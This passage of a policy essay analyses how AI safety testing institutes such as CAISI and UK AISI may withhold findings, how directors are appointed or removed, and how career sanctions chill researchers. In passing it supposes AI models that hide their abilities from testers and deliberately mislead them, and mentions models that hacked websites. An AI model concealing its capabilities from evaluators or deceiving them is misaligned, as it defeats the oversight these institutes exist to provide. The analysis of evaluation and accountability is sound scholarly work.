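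Which policy does more harm depends on the reader. If an institute withholds every dangerous result, a hospital that knows this can get a safe model by buying one with a published report. The hospital would be worse off under a total halt on publication, because it would have no reports to use and any model it picked would have a 20% chance of being dangerous.

A hospital that trusts the published record may do much worse. Because reports are withheld selectively, it sees 640 reports and no dangerous models, and may conclude that dangerous models hardly exist. If it then buys a model without a report, that model has a 56% chance of being dangerous. A total halt would deprive all readers of the evidence, but the hospital would at least know that it lacked information.

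If an institute published a list of the tests it had begun, outsiders could see which ones had no report. Suppose the institute tests 900 of the 1,000 models and gets its 800 conclusive results from them. At *w* = 1 it publishes 640 reports, so readers of the list can count 260 tests without one. If they know that about one test in nine is inconclusive, they would expect only 100 tests without a report. Of the 260 models without reports, 180 are dangerous, or 69%, compared with 20% of the models the institute never tested.

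If the list also showed which tests had produced conclusive results, everyone would know the evidence existed. A missing report would then prove the model was dangerous, and Grossman's argument would apply again. During a total halt, the list would show how many reports were missing but not which ones contained bad results.

Without such a list, readers need a long record to detect withholding. An institute that withheld nothing would still have a 17% chance of publishing no dangerous findings after covering ten models. After 40 models, the chance would be about 0.1%.

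An institute can also avoid bad findings by not looking for them. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies a sender who initially knows no more than anyone else and can privately gather information before speaking. An institute that expects a favoured model to do badly on a test could skip it and truthfully say it had withheld nothing. A list of tests would show that omission too.

### Where the example is too simple

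Readers rarely know *w*. Suppose they think an institute is equally likely to publish everything or to withhold every dangerous result. They will then infer from its silence about a model that there is a 43% chance the model is dangerous. If the institute in fact publishes everything, the correct figure is 20%, and keeping its publication policy secret brings unwarranted suspicion on the developers of models it never managed to test.

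Dangerous models may also be harder to test, for instance because some hide their abilities. If the institute got conclusive results on only 60% of dangerous models but 80% of safe ones, a third of its unreported models would be dangerous even if it published every conclusive result. An outsider could mistake this for withholding.

Real results are usually graded. Suppose each model gets a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely, and the institute again has results on 80% of models. It wants models to look safe, and readers understand this. It will withhold any score below the average that readers assign to unreported models, since silence then looks better than the truth. That cutoff, *t*, solves the equation

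*t* = (0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)) / (0.2 + 0.8 × *t*/100)

and comes to about 31. The institute publishes scores of 40, which are below average, and hides scores of 20. Readers may take the mediocre results as evidence of candour, but they are compatible with a policy of hiding the worst. If the institute had results on 95% of models, the cutoff would fall to about 18.

Published reports can also leave out results. Milgrom considered a buyer who can absorb only some of the salesman's data, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the most favourable pieces. If an institute runs ten tests and publishes a summary of the four most reassuring, a reader who knows there were ten can infer that the other six went no better than the worst of those four, but a reader who thinks there were only four can't infer anything about the rest. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence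 Spaces* (2019) notes a common theme in such models, that unravelling fails when the amount of evidence is uncertain and the sender can't prove that there is no more.

The Associated Press reported that some critics fear CAISI's findings could be "altered or muted" to please the technology industry. Counting reports would be unlikely to reveal this, because the reports would still appear. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement in which developers could request the removal of sensitive information for a limited time, while the evaluators kept control of the text. Under a similar proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a developer could not remove a finding only because it was unfavourable. Such rules would make edits easier to interpret, because a reader who trusted them could assume that a blacked-out paragraph contained sensitive details rather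 than an unfavourable finding.

### More than one evaluator

Other evaluators may publish what one institute withholds. Suppose the domestic institute withholds every dangerous result, while a foreign institute also independently gets conclusive results on 80% of models and publishes all of them. The foreign institute exposes 160 of the 200 dangerous models. The number of models with no report from either body falls from 360 to 72, although 56% of those 72 are still dangerous.

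If both institutes withhold every dangerous result, 232 models have no report and 86% of them are dangerous. Readers who know about the withholding should therefore worry more when both reports are missing than when only one is. But the calculation assumes that the institutes miss dangerous abilities in different models, and a model that hides its abilities from one institute may also hide them from the other.

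Outside news can also prompt the release of withheld results. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) considered managers who stay silent until investors hear bad news from someone else. The managers then disclose information showing that things are less bad than investors fear, which reveals that they had been withholding it. An institute might likewise release its own less alarming results after a university team published an alarming test of a model the institute had already examined.

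More evaluators do not always produce more information. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that, under some conditions, senders disclose more when others do if concealing information harms them, but less if disclosing it harms them. When disclosure is what harms them, adding a sender can leave the reader worse off. For example, if publishing risks a quarrel with a powerful company, two institutes may each leave it to the other.

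## Choosing and removing the people who lead safety work

A government can influence what its testing institute finds by choosing the director, even if it never suppresses a report. The director decides which models to test, which odd results to investigate further and when a draft is finished. A small institute can't run every test, so a director who thinks fears about deceptive models are exaggerated will probably spend the money on something else, even if no minister asks for this.

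### Control without an order

A government can intervene most easily before a director starts, because there are no findings yet and rejected candidates rarely learn why they were turned down. It can ask candidates about their politics or rule out people who have worked for a particular company. Excluding one company's former staff matters more in AI safety than in most fields, because few organisations have trained people to test frontier models, and most of those are developers.

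Removing a director also affects the next one, who will want to know what her predecessor did wrong and can avoid repeating it without being told to. If the government never explains the dismissal, she may avoid more than it intended.

When an institute's top post stays empty, deputies can keep routine tests going, but they may hesitate to publish a finding that would start a dispute with a large company. An acting head may also hesitate if she wants the permanent job, or may be busy with another job. But vacancies also have innocent causes, such as slow security checks and salaries far below those in industry, so a vacancy alone is poor evidence that a government wants a weak institute.

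A government can also keep the director but change whom the staff report to. Testers who brief the president's advisers every week will soon learn which subjects annoy the advisers, even without written instructions.

The last method is to make staff easier to dismiss. A US agency normally must give a reason for firing a career civil servant, who can appeal to an outside board. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management issued a final rule that removes these protections from career staff in a new category called Schedule Policy/Career, which covers posts that influence policy. The category revives Schedule F, which President Trump created in October 2020 and President Biden abolished three months later. The office expected the new category to cover about 50,000 posts, or 2% of the federal workforce.

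The rule took effect on March 9, 2026, but the president must issue a further order naming the posts before anyone is moved into the category. Unions have challenged the scheme in court. A CAISI tester who only measures models would be an odd choice for the category, but one who also drafts guidance for other agencies might qualify.

Supporters of the rule argue that elected leaders need to be able to remove officials who obstruct their policies. The rule forbids agencies from demanding personal loyalty to the president, but that ban may be hard to enforce because an agency that doesn't have to prove its reason for a dismissal can easily hide a bad one.

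### Loyalty and expertise

The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked in *Dictators and their Viziers* (2011) why rulers so often surround themselves with mediocre people. In their model, a ruler relies on a vizier who may be tempted to join a plot. A mediocre vizier is safer to employ because he is less able to tell a strong enemy from a weak one, and so to know when betrayal would benefit him. Rulers therefore give up some competence to get loyalty, and weak rulers give up the most because they have the most to fear from a plot.

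An AI institute's director can threaten a government politically, even though the institute is not expected to stage a coup. A director who understands the tests well also knows which finding would embarrass the government most, and journalists would believe her if she resigned over it. A minister in a democracy has less reason than a dictator to fear talented staff, because he can return safely to private life if he loses office.

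Loyal staff can also fail to tell a well-meaning superior the truth. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast considered a manager who can't directly check a subordinate's work and so compares it with his own impression. This works up to a point, because a subordinate who investigates properly will agree with a well-informed manager more often than a subordinate who guesses. But if the subordinate can work out what the manager thinks, she can get the reward for agreeing by repeating it.

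As a hypothetical example, suppose a minister's hunch about whether a model is dangerous is right 70% of the time, and a diligent tester is independently right 90% of the time. They will agree in 66% of cases (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), while a lazy tester who flips a coin will agree with the minister in only 50%. Rewarding agreement therefore favors the diligent tester over the lazy one, but it most favors a tester who simply repeats the minister's hunch, because she agrees with him every time. Her reports are right in only 70% of cases and give the government no new information.

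Prendergast concluded that stronger incentives can produce more effort but less honesty, and that a flat salary may sometimes work better. The problem is worst when nobody can check the answer later. It is fairly easy to check whether a model can break into a simulated network, but much harder to check whether it deliberately misled its testers. A tester therefore has more room to tell her superior what he wants to hear about deception.

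In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty argue that officials will work to become experts only if they expect to stay in their jobs and have some say over decisions. Learning a government job well takes years, and much of what an official learns is of little use elsewhere. Job security alone isn't enough, because knowledge that never affects a decision is of no use to someone who cares about policy.

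Their model fits AI testing only in part. A tester's technical skills are very valuable outside government, so she would acquire many of them even if the government kept overruling her. But she would have less reason to learn how a power grid's operators respond to an attack, or how to get three security agencies to agree on a test. If a government keeps overruling its testers, they may take their technical skills to a company.

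Gailmard and Patty also identified a drawback of giving experts discretion. Discretion attracts and keeps people with strong views about policy, whom they call zealots, while people who care less have less reason to stay. An institute that gives its testers wide discretion may fill up with people who were worried about AI before they ran any tests. This strengthens the democratic argument for political control.

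Loyalty can also make a warning more persuasive. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that a decision-maker can rationally prefer a biased adviser, because advice that goes against the adviser's known bias is especially informative. If a director known for supporting American AI companies told the president that an American model was too dangerous to release, the president would have good reason to listen, whereas the same warning from a lifelong critic of those companies might not change the president's mind. Loyalty has this benefit only if the director is willing to give the warning.

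To combine skill and candour in one example, again with invented numbers, suppose the models in use contain 100 dangers. An institute led by an expert detects 90 and reports them all, while one led by a loyalist detects 70 and reports 35.

| | Reports all it detects | Reports half |
|---|---|---|
| **Detects 90 of 100 dangers** | 90 | 45 |
| **Detects 70 of 100 dangers** | 70 | 35 |

The public learns of 90 dangers under the expert and 35 under the loyalist. Withholding findings does more damage here than lack of skill, since a less skilled but candid director would report 70 dangers, while a skilled one who withheld findings would report only 45. The government also learns less under the loyalist. Even with full access to the loyalist's files, it would not know about 30 of the dangers, compared with ten under the expert. A government that wants to know the findings but keep them secret would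 do better to hire the expert and control what she publishes.

The illustration assumes that every reported danger is real. If the expert also raised 60 false alarms, two in five of her 150 warnings would be wrong, and a hospital that acted on all of them would waste a lot of money. But it would still hear about far more real dangers than it would under the loyalist.

### Lewis's evidence on political appointees

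In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), the political scientist David Lewis tested whether political appointees manage government programmes worse than career officials do. The title refers to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which introduced hiring on merit in the US civil service. Lewis used scores that President George W. Bush's budget office had given to several hundred federal programmes. Scores were out of 100, with half the points for results and the rest for purpose, planning and management.

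Lewis compared programmes in bureaus run by appointees with those in bureaus run by career officials. After allowing for differences in the programmes and their agencies, programmes under appointees scored roughly five points lower. Appointees tended to have more education and more private-sector experience, but neither was associated with higher scores. Career officials had more experience in their bureaus and stayed longer in their posts. Both were associated with higher scores and seemed to explain much of the career officials' advantage.

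The main objection is that presidents choose where to place appointees. They may send them to troubled agencies to fix them, in which case the poor performance came first, or to politically disputed programmes whose results are harder to measure. Lewis could adjust for differences he could observe, such as the type of programme, but not for everything a president knew when filling the post. The scores were also subjective, although any bias in the president's own budget office would more likely have favoured his appointees.

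The five-point difference is modest, and the study concerns management rather than honesty, so a well-run institute could score highly and still hide its findings. The result about time in the post is probably the most useful for AI testing, because it applies to any director who leaves quickly, whoever appointed her.

### Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns to lead CAISI. He had researched AI safety at OpenAI, where he was lead author on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper on whether weak supervisors can get good work out of stronger models. According to MeriTalk, his LinkedIn profile shows him at Anthropic from December 2024.

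Anthropic was then in a bitter dispute with the government. It had told the Pentagon not to use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, responded by declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can cut a company off from military business.

There are two accounts of what happened next. The Washington Post, as summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), reported that Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Its anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic. One source added that some senior White House figures had not known in advance that he had been selected.

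The Commerce Department's account appeared that Thursday, April 23, in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Mitchell reported that the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Daily Signal, which published the story, later removed its original statement that Burns would leave CAISI.

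The accounts conflict less than they seem to, since a person in his first week can be both at work and still in onboarding. They differ mainly over who made the decision, and only the Post's sources gave a reason. The Wall Street Journal, in the story that the Hindustan Times carried, also reported that the White House had abruptly asked Burns to resign, and that some officials attributed this to the feud with Anthropic. The department did not deny this in its reported statement. The White House therefore probably removed Burns, most likely because of his link to Anthropic, but both newspapers relied on unnamed sources.

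### The case against hiring from laboratories

A government could reasonably object to Burns without holding a grudge. CAISI tests Anthropic's models, so he would have been judging the work of people who were his colleagues a few weeks earlier. He would also have seen unreleased models from Anthropic's competitors, and might have gone back to Anthropic afterwards. Under federal ethics rules, officials generally must stay out of specific matters involving a company that employed them in the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless the agency authorises them to take part. A CAISI director who could not work on Anthropic's models would have missed some of the center's most important tests in 2026.

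Experts hired from universities and think tanks can also have conflicts of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* describes how Jason Matheny, a senior official in the Biden White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from the Georgetown research center that Matheny had founded. They had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some people called this a conflict of interest. Because the field has few donors, experts without such ties may be hard to find.

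Selling shares removes part of the conflict. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. Ball thought the administration had removed Burns because of Anthropic, and called the removal "a dumb but predictable own goal". A director who sells his shares may still have friends at the company or return to it later. An institute can address this by having someone else approve tests of his former employer and by making him wait before he goes back.

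The reported objection was also specific to Anthropic. Burns had worked at OpenAI too, which drew no reported objection, although his more recent job did create the stronger conflict. The administration has also been willing to hire from industry. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who ran its AI policy at first, were venture capitalists, and in November 2026 Trump nominated a security executive from the data company Palantir to lead the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Under a consistent rule about conflicts of interest, all of them would have faced similar questions. The test for distortion, adapted to appointments, is whether Burns would have kept the job if his last employer had been on good terms with the White House, and he probably would have.

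None of this shows that CAISI's findings changed. Burns left before he could have published much, and no one has identified a test the center dropped as a result. The more likely effect is on recruitment, because a researcher considering selling her shares and moving to Washington now knows she could lose the job within a week.

### Chris Fall and the vacancy

Replacing Burns with Fall does not fit Egorov and Sonin's model neatly, because Fall was not obviously an unqualified loyalist. In Trump's first term he directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science and temporarily led the department's agency for high-risk energy research. He had also held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical work for the government. He had far more experience of running federal science than Burns, who knew far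 more about frontier models.

Fall resigned on July 20, 2026, after about three months. NDTV reported that the administration did not disclose why. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary. This may be true, but in its April statement the department called him the "next Director" and did not mention a time limit.

Shortly before Fall's departure, in June, the administration reportedly halted CAISI's public assessments, and the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed access to advanced models with foreign leaders. The department lifted the controls after two or three weeks. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic as saying that CAISI's researchers had tested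 its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The center's findings had helped a company that was in a dispute with the administration, but no source has connected those findings, or the halt to public assessments, with Fall's departure.

Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, replaced him three weeks later. Raman is a qualified scientist and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University. He doesn't depend on CAISI for his job, as an ordinary acting head might, but he also has to run the rest of NIST. In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". On November 8 the Associated Press reported that CAISI still had none, and there has been no report of an appointment since.

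The long vacancy at CAISI is not unusual for the administration. CISA, which defends civilian networks, has lacked a Senate-confirmed director since the end of the Biden presidency, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*. Trump's first nominee withdrew after waiting more than a year. The CAISI vacancy may therefore reflect a general difficulty in filling posts more than a wish to weaken AI testing. An acting head can also do well. Nick Andersen, who has led CISA since February, has won respect from both parties, but his reputation has not made up for the agency's loss of staff and of many partners' trust.

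CAISI also needs a permanent director because it negotiates with companies over access to unreleased models, and a director who may be gone next month can't promise them much. If Lewis is right about time in the post, having three leaders in four months would weaken the center even if each was well qualified.

### Moving CAISI closer to the White House

Under the plan reported in October, the three senior CAISI officials moving to the White House would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. CNA, citing The Information, added that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to co-manage the center. If so, they became involved at about the time Burns was hired and removed. Cairncross's reported instruction in June to stop publishing would then have come from someone who helped run CAISI, and would look less like interference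 by a rival office.

A White House official told The Information that the move was a response to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some evidence supports this explanation. Burns's selection apparently surprised senior people in the White House, and CAISI had little say over the export controls in June. The center's staff would be more likely to prevent such mistakes if they worked near the decision-makers.

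Closeness could also bring money. Kratsios has told Congress that CAISI needs more resources, and a president's science adviser can do more for its budget than a director several levels down in the Commerce Department. Critics worry that the center's findings would become less candid. Both could happen. By the logic of Prendergast's model, the more a tester's career depends on people whose opinions she knows, the more she gains by agreeing with them, even if they also pay her better.

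The arrangement described to the Associated Press in November was informal, so it is harder to judge than a published order, which would specify who can assign tests and who approves reports. When an arrangement is informal, a congressional committee may not be able to find out who dropped a test, and a new adviser can change it without telling anyone.

In November the administration replaced one of the two supervisors, Cairncross, with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer and a former cybersecurity executive at Unilever and other companies. Cairncross had been a longtime Republican National Committee official, and senators had questioned his lack of cyber experience before confirming him. A person familiar with the change told the Wall Street Journal that Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces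 Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

This is roughly what we would expect from Egorov and Sonin's trade-off when incompetence does more harm. Banks, airlines and federal agencies had suffered outages after installing fixes for flaws that AI had found, and the public could see the results. A weak testing institute may never create the same pressure, because nobody notices the dangers it misses until something goes wrong. However, the explanation comes from one unnamed person, and Cairncross had also clashed with colleagues, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It is not known whether CAISI's officials now report to Davies.

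### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. Clayton is a lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter names as vice chairs Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Office of Personnel Management head Scott Kupor. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, and Sacks takes part from outside the government.

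The force has 120 days to report to the president, until about February 1, 2027. It is to cover AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the danger of too much regulation. It is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

None of the people named in these reports runs an AI testing body. The force can still ask CAISI for evidence, but officials from intelligence, defence and trade regulation will decide how much weight to give it. Hegseth has fought publicly with one of the main developers. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and Michael in charge frames model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion. He thought this would overshadow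 risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights.

In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), however, Clayton said companies were responsible when their models hacked websites, and that the task force was working on how they should report such incidents. The charter reportedly also includes the question of whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches. A reporting duty would give the government more findings than it has now, but the public would benefit only if the government had to publish them. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, complained that the force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Trump created the force, and a later president could easily abolish it.

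### Leadership at UK AISI

UK AISI resembles CAISI in several ways that might seem worrying. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, its technology chief also advises the prime minister, and many of its staff come from AI companies.

Even so, UK AISI has continued to publish. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days later, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). An intelligence background and an interim title don't necessarily prevent publication. Beaumont had worked on AI at GCHQ, so he brought expertise in the subject as well as a habit of secrecy.

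Britain also handled a tie to Anthropic differently. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs the institute, was an early backer of the company and sold his stake after joining the institute. He told The New York Times that this was "expensive". Anthropic's value had risen from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion. He still knows people at the company, but he no longer has a financial interest in how its models perform in tests.

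The comparison is limited because the British government was not in a legal fight with Anthropic, so keeping Hogarth did it little political harm. UK AISI also pays better than many government bodies, with salaries of up to £145,000 for staff below its senior leaders, and those who work there have not had to worry about losing their jobs because of a former employer. A fairer comparison would need a British director whose last company had just defied the Ministry of Defence.

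## Career sanctions and the silence they produce

A researcher who publishes an unwelcome finding can lose her job, security clearance, grant, visa or reputation. Different officials control each of these, and the law makes some much easier to take away than others.

### What an authority can take away

When a US agency dismisses a career employee, she can generally demand a written reason and appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, unless the president has moved her post into the less protected category created in 2026. New staff are on probation for their first year or two. During that time, the agency can dismiss them after a short notice, and they can appeal only on narrow grounds. A young institute that is still hiring will have many staff on probation.

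The agency that grants a clearance can also revoke it. Under a 1995 executive order, the agency should normally explain its reasons, let the holder reply and offer an appeal to a senior panel, but its head can skip these steps by certifying that they would harm national security. Courts rarely intervene. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the merits of a clearance decision, because nobody has a right to a clearance and the executive is responsible for predicting who might betray a secret. A tester whose post requires a clearance can therefore lose it for a reason that no outside body will examine.

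People who lose a security clearance sometimes never learn why. On August 19, 2025, the director of national intelligence revoked 37 clearances and announced it in a post on X that accused the holders of politicising intelligence. *Purged by Tweet* (The Steady State and Hannah, 2026) gives a first-hand account from Harry Hannah, who had worked in intelligence for 41 years. He writes that he heard the news from a friend, had no warning or interview, and still does not know what he supposedly did. At least one person has challenged a revocation with some success. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked the summary revocation of a clearance held by Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers.

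A funding agency can end a grant that no longer serves its priorities. It must give written reasons, and the recipient can object within the agency. In an emergency order in August 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that most lawsuits over cancelled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but generally cannot make an agency resume a project. An agency can refuse a new application even more easily. Most proposals fail anyway, so a researcher can rarely show that hers was rejected because of her last paper.

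The State Department is mainly responsible for visas. According to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the secretary of state can bar a foreigner whose entry might seriously harm foreign policy, and can make a foreigner already living in the country deportable on much the same ground. Congress barred him from doing either on the basis of a person's beliefs, statements or associations if they would be lawful in the United States. He can override that limit if he personally decides that a compelling foreign policy interest is at stake, but he must then notify four congressional committees. A person facing deportation gets a hearing, but courts seldom review visa refusals. Some governments also stop their own researchers from leaving, as China has reportedly done with some AI staff.

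Any official with an audience can damage a researcher's reputation without giving a reason or offering an appeal. Federal law bars most libel suits against the government and protects officials who speak as part of their jobs. Legislators can do similar damage with an investigation. A House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was censorship. Nobody had banned the observatory's research, but the court recounts that it lost its funding and leadership under pressure from that inquiry and private lawsuits, and eventually wound down.

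### What public employees may say

The First Amendment gives public employees some protection against punishment for what they say. Marvin Pickering, a schoolteacher in Illinois, wrote to a newspaper to criticise how his school board raised and spent money, and the board dismissed him. The Supreme Court ruled in his favour in *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968). It told courts to weigh the employee's interest, as a citizen, in commenting on matters of public concern against the government's interest in running its services efficiently.

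*Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) greatly narrowed this protection. Richard Ceballos, a Los Angeles prosecutor, wrote a memo to his supervisors saying that a sworn statement used to get a search warrant contained serious errors. He claimed that his office then retaliated against him. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that employees who speak as part of their official duties are not speaking as citizens. The First Amendment therefore does not protect them from discipline for that speech, and courts do not carry out the weighing that *Pickering* otherwise requires.

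Government testers almost always report safety findings as part of their official duties. If CAISI pays a tester to find out whether a model deceives people, telling her superiors that it does is part of her job, even though they are the people who could act on it. They could demote her for the report without violating the First Amendment, however accurate it is. She would have more protection if she wrote a newspaper article about AI policy on her own time. *Lane v. Franks* (2014) also protects truthful testimony under oath that falls outside an employee's ordinary duties, even if it concerns things she learned at work.

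The majority in *Garcetti* reasoned that a government must be able to judge and correct the work it commissions, and that judges should not settle every dispute over a memo. That reasoning is sensible when a report is badly done. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that the rule gives employees a reason to go public before they talk to their superiors. An AI institute should want its testers to report flaws internally first, so that the developer has time to fix them before attackers hear about them. Separate whistleblower statutes protect some internal reports.

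The Court left open whether *Garcetti* applies to scholarship and teaching at public universities, and several appeals courts have since held that it does not. A professor at a state university may therefore have constitutional protection that a CAISI tester would lack for publishing the same finding. She must still show that her speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, and the employer wins if it proves that it would have dismissed her anyway, which may be easy during large budget cuts.

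### A small model of the chilling effect

Most of the silence comes from people who have not been punished. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 researchers each have an unwelcome finding. Each will speak unless she thinks the chance of punishment is above her personal limit, and the limits are spread evenly from 0 to 10%. If everyone puts the chance at 1%, 90 will speak and ten will stay silent. If the government then publicly dismisses one researcher and everyone raises their estimate to 4%, only 60 will speak. The dismissal has silenced 30 more people, who all kept their jobs.

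Researchers' silence depends on the perceived chance of punishment, not the true chance. If the government shows that a dismissed researcher sold a company's secrets, her colleagues may go on thinking that honest researchers face a 1% risk. If it gives no reason, they have to guess which of her actions led to her dismissal, and will probably avoid several.

The risk of sanctions can also silence some researchers more than others. Suppose 40 of the 100 are foreigners who could lose their right to live in the country as well as their jobs, so the highest risk they will accept ranges only from 0 to 5%. At a perceived risk of 1%, 54 of the 60 citizens and 32 of the 40 foreigners speak. At 4%, 36 citizens speak but only eight foreigners do. Subjects studied mostly by foreigners would therefore lose more of their public discussion.

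A finding is more likely to be disclosed if several people know it. If three researchers know of a finding and each decides independently whether to speak, the chance that at least one is willing falls only from 99.9% to about 94% when the perceived risk rises from 1% to 4%. But colleagues share an employer and hear the same rumours, so they are likely to fall silent together. At a small institute, only one person may fully understand a given test.

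Silence can also cause more silence. If an authority punishes a fixed number of speakers each year, each person who stops speaking raises the risk for those who continue. With two punishments a year and 90 speakers, each speaker faces a 2.2% risk, and only 78 are willing to speak at that risk. Those 78 face a slightly higher risk, so more of them stop, and the number settles at about 72. With three punishments a year, the number falls from 90 to 67, then to 55, and eventually to zero. A modest increase in punishment can therefore silence a field that was previously only cautious, though a real authority would run out of people to punish before everyone stopped speaking.

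The model leaves out how serious the finding is. A researcher might accept a 20% risk of dismissal to warn of a mass poisoning but refuse a 1% risk to report a flaw in a travel app. Researchers would then withhold minor warnings first, including some early ones that would have made the serious warning unnecessary.

### Oppenheimer's clearance

In the best-known career sanction against an American scientist, the Atomic Energy Commission suspended J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. Oppenheimer had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos and later chaired the committee of scientists that advised the commission. In 1949 the committee recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Most of the commission's charges against him concerned his past links with communists, but one concerned his opposition to the bomb.

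A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in April and May 1954. It found him loyal and discreet with secrets but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission then voted 4 to 1 against him, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire. It cited his character and associations and said his advice about the bomb played no part in its decision. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

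Oppenheimer's case differs from AI safety research because he advised on weapons policy and did not publish a finding about a dangerous product. The government also had a good reason to investigate him, since he had admitted lying to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. Still, the written charges treated his technical advice as evidence against him, and every other adviser could read them. He remained director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, a job that did not require a security clearance, but a tester whose only laboratory is classified would have no similar job to fall back on.

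### Krebs and SentinelOne

Chris Krebs was the first director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. President Trump fired him in 2020 after Krebs said there had been no technological problems with that year's presidential election, according to The Record's *Trump orders probe of former CISA Director Chris Krebs over alleged censorship* (2025). In April 2025 Trump signed a White House memorandum against him, *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*.

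The memorandum accuses Krebs of pressing social media companies to suppress conservative views. A government has reason to investigate an official who did that. But it also faults him for denying that the election was rigged and dismissing "serious vulnerabilities with voting machines". There he was judging the security of technical systems as head of the agency responsible for assessing them. Krebs did not work on AI safety, but an official who declared a favoured AI model unsafe, or a distrusted one safe, would be making the same kind of judgment.

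The sanction also reached people who had nothing to do with the election. The White House told agencies to suspend the clearances of people at organisations associated with Krebs, and named the cybersecurity company SentinelOne, where he was chief intelligence and public policy officer. SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees held clearances, so the damage to the company was small, but any firm considering hiring a disfavoured official could see that it might be punished too. Krebs soon left SentinelOne, and Uren (2025) wrote that the memorandum had forced him out.

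Reuters asked 33 large cybersecurity companies and three industry groups for comment on the order, and only one of the industry groups commented. This is weak evidence of fear because companies often decline to comment on politics, though security firms usually comment readily on security. Curlee (2026) argues more generally in *The Censorship Machine* that public retaliation has taught current and former public servants to stay silent.

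### The 2025 dismissals at NIST

There is little reason to think the 2025 dismissals at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, were punishment for anyone's findings. In February, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 probationary staff. Axios wrote that the cuts would leave CAISI "gutted". On March 3 NIST dismissed 73 people. Sources told Axios (2025) that 42 of them worked in the offices that subsidise chip manufacturing, and none were technical staff.

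NIST chose whom to fire by employment status during government-wide cuts, so retaliation is an unlikely motive. The firings followed a ruling by a federal court in California that the Office of Personnel Management could not order agencies to fire their employees. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) describes them as coming despite that ruling, but the agencies it lists do not include NIST or the Commerce Department.

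The dismissals may still have had some chilling effect, because they reminded new employees how little protection they had. For two weeks, a tester on probation could reasonably think her job was at risk whatever she wrote. That might have made her more cautious, or bolder, since staying silent would not have protected her job.

### Visas and online harms

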